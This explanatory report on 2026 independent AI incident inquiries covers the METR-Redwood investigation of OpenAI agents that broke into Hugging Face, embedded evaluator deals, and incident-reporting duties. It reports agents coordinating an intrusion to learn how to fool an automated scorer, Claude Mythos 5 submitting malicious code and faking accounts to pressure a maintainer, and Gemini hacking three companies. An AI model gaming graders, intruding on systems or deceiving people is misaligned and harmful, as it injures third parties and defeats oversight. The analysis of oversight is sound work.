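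The agreement also limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

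METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The table compares the access METR asked for with what the researchers got, using the summary of METR's proposal in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | One of two; not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
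| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated the internal model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Without the return visits, the researchers would have stopped after two days with less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it added a larger set, covering agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated from the results that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity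 on that board.

Even so, the researchers couldn't read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records. The same model had run about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

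### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model had been trained and used.

The researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They also stated publicly that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but they can learn from it whether the people who saw the full evidence think the cuts matter. It doesn't cover facts that the scope kept the researchers from seeing.

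OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims but don't identify the affected decisions, so readers can't tell whether they softened a few phrases or left something out.

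### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI also published its own report on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares it with the report by METR and Redwood. OpenAI covered everything from the events before the intrusion to its own response, and conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. METR and Redwood covered a much shorter period but wrote more than twice as many pages.

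METR and Redwood's report contained much more direct evidence of the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's did. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack, and quoted the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's report was nearly all text, gave only a hypothetical example of a message, and left out the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. METR and Redwood described the prompt's main instructions, though that description didn't include the full text.

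The inquiry also corrected OpenAI's public account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI had said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the hacking exercises. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. A first notice to an authority in July would probably have given the wrong motive, even if OpenAI had written it in good faith.

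However, neither report gives an independent account of what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The outside researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. Hugging Face's own report, which Forlini found more technical than OpenAI's, provides a separate check on what happened to its servers, but a victim can't see the developer's internal alerts. So OpenAI is still the only source for the dates on which its staff noticed earlier warnings, including those of 27 June and 5 July.

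### The case for voluntary access

Critics said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also said an inquiry shouldn't count as independent if the company under investigation controls access and redactions. Some wanted a neutral body with a legal right to investigate, like the US body that investigates plane crashes. Critics also objected to using a model that had taken part in the incident to analyse the evidence.

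Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI was still investigating when the researchers arrived, and its staff answered questions and collected extra data during a busy period. Wijk and colleagues consider this an excellent precedent. OpenAI said it was publishing its lessons to help other developers contain and monitor their models.

Early access is useful because the correction about the motive depended on transcripts that OpenAI had no clear duty to show anyone, and a public body might have taken months to obtain them. But the critics are right that voluntary access has limits. A company is unlikely to invite researchers to find out whether it broke a reporting deadline, and researchers who insist on asking may not be invited back. For the most serious cases, GovAI recommends investigators with legal powers, who wouldn't need an invitation.

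### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face incident, developers began to give evaluators longer-term access. The main reason, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), was that outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but the incident arose much earlier in development.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication.

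OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table compares these arrangements with the Hugging Face inquiry.

| Arrangement | Scope | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Seven questions about the Hugging Face incident | Could redact any non-public information |
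| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Can require some redactions, but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; how well internal alignment tests work | As for Apollo Research, plus a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |
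| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Part of a programme on alignment, safeguards and monitoring | As for Apollo Research |

None of these arrangements appears to require the evaluator to tell a public authority about an incident. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had included incident reporting among the tasks of embedded evaluators, but the pledge didn't specify a recipient or a deadline. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

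Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also state whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal in an incident. In the Hugging Face case, an internal-only model ran about 95% of the agents. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo can use that right to let readers know that something is missing,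 but not what.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable if the finding would help an attacker, but it doesn't justify delaying a confidential notice to an authority. An agreement could give the company 30 days to repair a fault before publication and still require someone to tell the authority within three days.

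Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the pledge, but welcomes its choice of evaluators and the fact that it acted voluntarily.

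### More access, but more redactions

METR's work at Anthropic shows that better access doesn't guarantee a more informative public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

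A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the company couldn't give it the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

OpenAI's redactions mattered less to the conclusions of the Hugging Face inquiry, probably largely because its subject was different. The speed of a company's research, and the reasons for it, are commercial secrets, more so than what an agent did to somebody else's servers. But an investigation into how training caused an agent's behaviour would involve many of the same secrets, so the cause of an incident may be harder to publish than the events.

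SE Gyges (2026) objects more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. These ties could still bias METR's work, though disclosing them helps readers judge that risk.

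Embedded evaluators can still help shorten detection delays. In March and October, METR published the results of two three-week exercises in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. The researchers found new weaknesses in both exercises. Fixing them could help the companies detect some future incidents sooner.

### When the evaluator's test causes the incident

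Evaluators can also cause incidents. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it found no resulting harm.

The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so its choices helped make the incident possible. This gives an evaluator a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour and the developer a reason to emphasise the test conditions. The institute and Anthropic both published an analysis in October. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), rather than simply blaming the test.

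Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google took nearly two months to say so publicly. That delay alone doesn't show who was slow. The laboratory might have taken weeks to notice the intrusions or to tell Google. Google might also have told the three companies privately long before it told the public.

The table shows who might have had to report incidents like these in 2026.

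| Who knows of the incident | When a duty might apply | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | If its contract requires a report | The developer | Set by the contract |
| A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice | If its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days after learning of its model's involvement |
| A frontier developer under California law | If the event is a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
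| The organisation attacked | If the GDPR or NIS2 covers the breach | Data protection or cyber authority | 72 hours for the GDPR; 24 hours for the first NIS2 warning |

California's definition fits neither case well. Nobody was reported dead or injured, and the deception category covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas Claude Mythos 5 deceived a stranger who maintained a software project. The Code of Practice fits the Gemini case better, because Google has signed it and the model broke into three companies. Whether that amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach depends partly on what the model reached.

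An evaluator can postpone a developer's reporting deadline under the Code by waiting to tell the developer about an incident. Suppose an evaluator discovers on 1 June that a model has broken into a company's systems, but tells the developer only on 21 June. The developer then has five days, until 26 June, to report it. The developer can meet that deadline even if the company under attack has gone 25 days without a warning.

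US medical device law offers a better model, because it requires hospitals to report deaths to both the regulator and the manufacturer. An AI law could similarly require an evaluator to tell the developer, the organisation attacked and an authority. This duty should also cover government bodies that test models, such as the UK institute, because a person whose software project is under attack needs a warning just as quickly whoever ran the test.

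### When an auditor has to tell the authorities

Financial auditors of listed US companies already have a duty of this kind. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what an auditor must do after finding signs of an illegal act:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the company's accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
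3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and management's failure to deal with it is serious enough to affect the auditor's opinion or justify resigning, the auditor reports to the full board.
4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

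If the board receives the auditor's report on Monday 1 February 2027, for example, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by Wednesday. But the law doesn't set a fixed number of days for the earlier steps, so weeks may pass between the first suspicion and the report to the board. The one-day limit mainly stops a board from withholding a serious finding from the SEC.

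Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the full findings go to a board committee. If the committee did nothing, Transluce could publish what the agreement allows, but the agreement doesn't require Transluce to send the full findings to an authority.

Adding such a duty to a voluntary agreement could make developers less willing to sign one. They might invite only evaluators who ask about harmless subjects, or invite nobody. A legal requirement to be audited partly solves this, because the company can't avoid the duty by sending the auditor away. It may still be able to choose a friendly auditor, so the law also needs rules on auditor independence.

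Illinois SB 315 requires developers, but not auditors, to report incidents. The annual audits it requires could reveal that a developer failed to report an incident or kept poor records, but they may come too late to serve as a warning. Combining annual audits with a duty like the one in Section 10A would at least get the auditor's most serious findings to the state quickly, even if the developer reported nothing.

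### Why the developer's deadline doesn't inform the auditor

A developer's incident reports go to an authority, often in confidence, so it can meet every reporting deadline without telling its auditor anything. A METR employee with broad access at Anthropic might come across an incident in internal messages, but an evaluator who sees only selected tests and transcripts probably wouldn't.

The simplest solution is for a law or contract to require the developer to send its auditor every incident report on the day of filing, along with any later corrections. The auditor could then compare each report with the logs while the logs still exist. To review incidents that the developer decides not to report, the auditor would also need the developer's list of suspected incidents and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

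Evaluators can also tell developers about incidents, after which a developer can no longer claim that it didn't know. Suppose that on 4 January 2027 an evaluator sends a developer logs that clearly show a critical safety incident. Under New York's reasonable-belief test, the developer's report would be due on 7 January. If the evaluator publishes its findings in March with the date of its message, the state can check whether the developer reported on time. Evaluators could make such checks possible by keeping dated records of what they tell developers and insisting that a company's right to redact doesn't extend to those dates.
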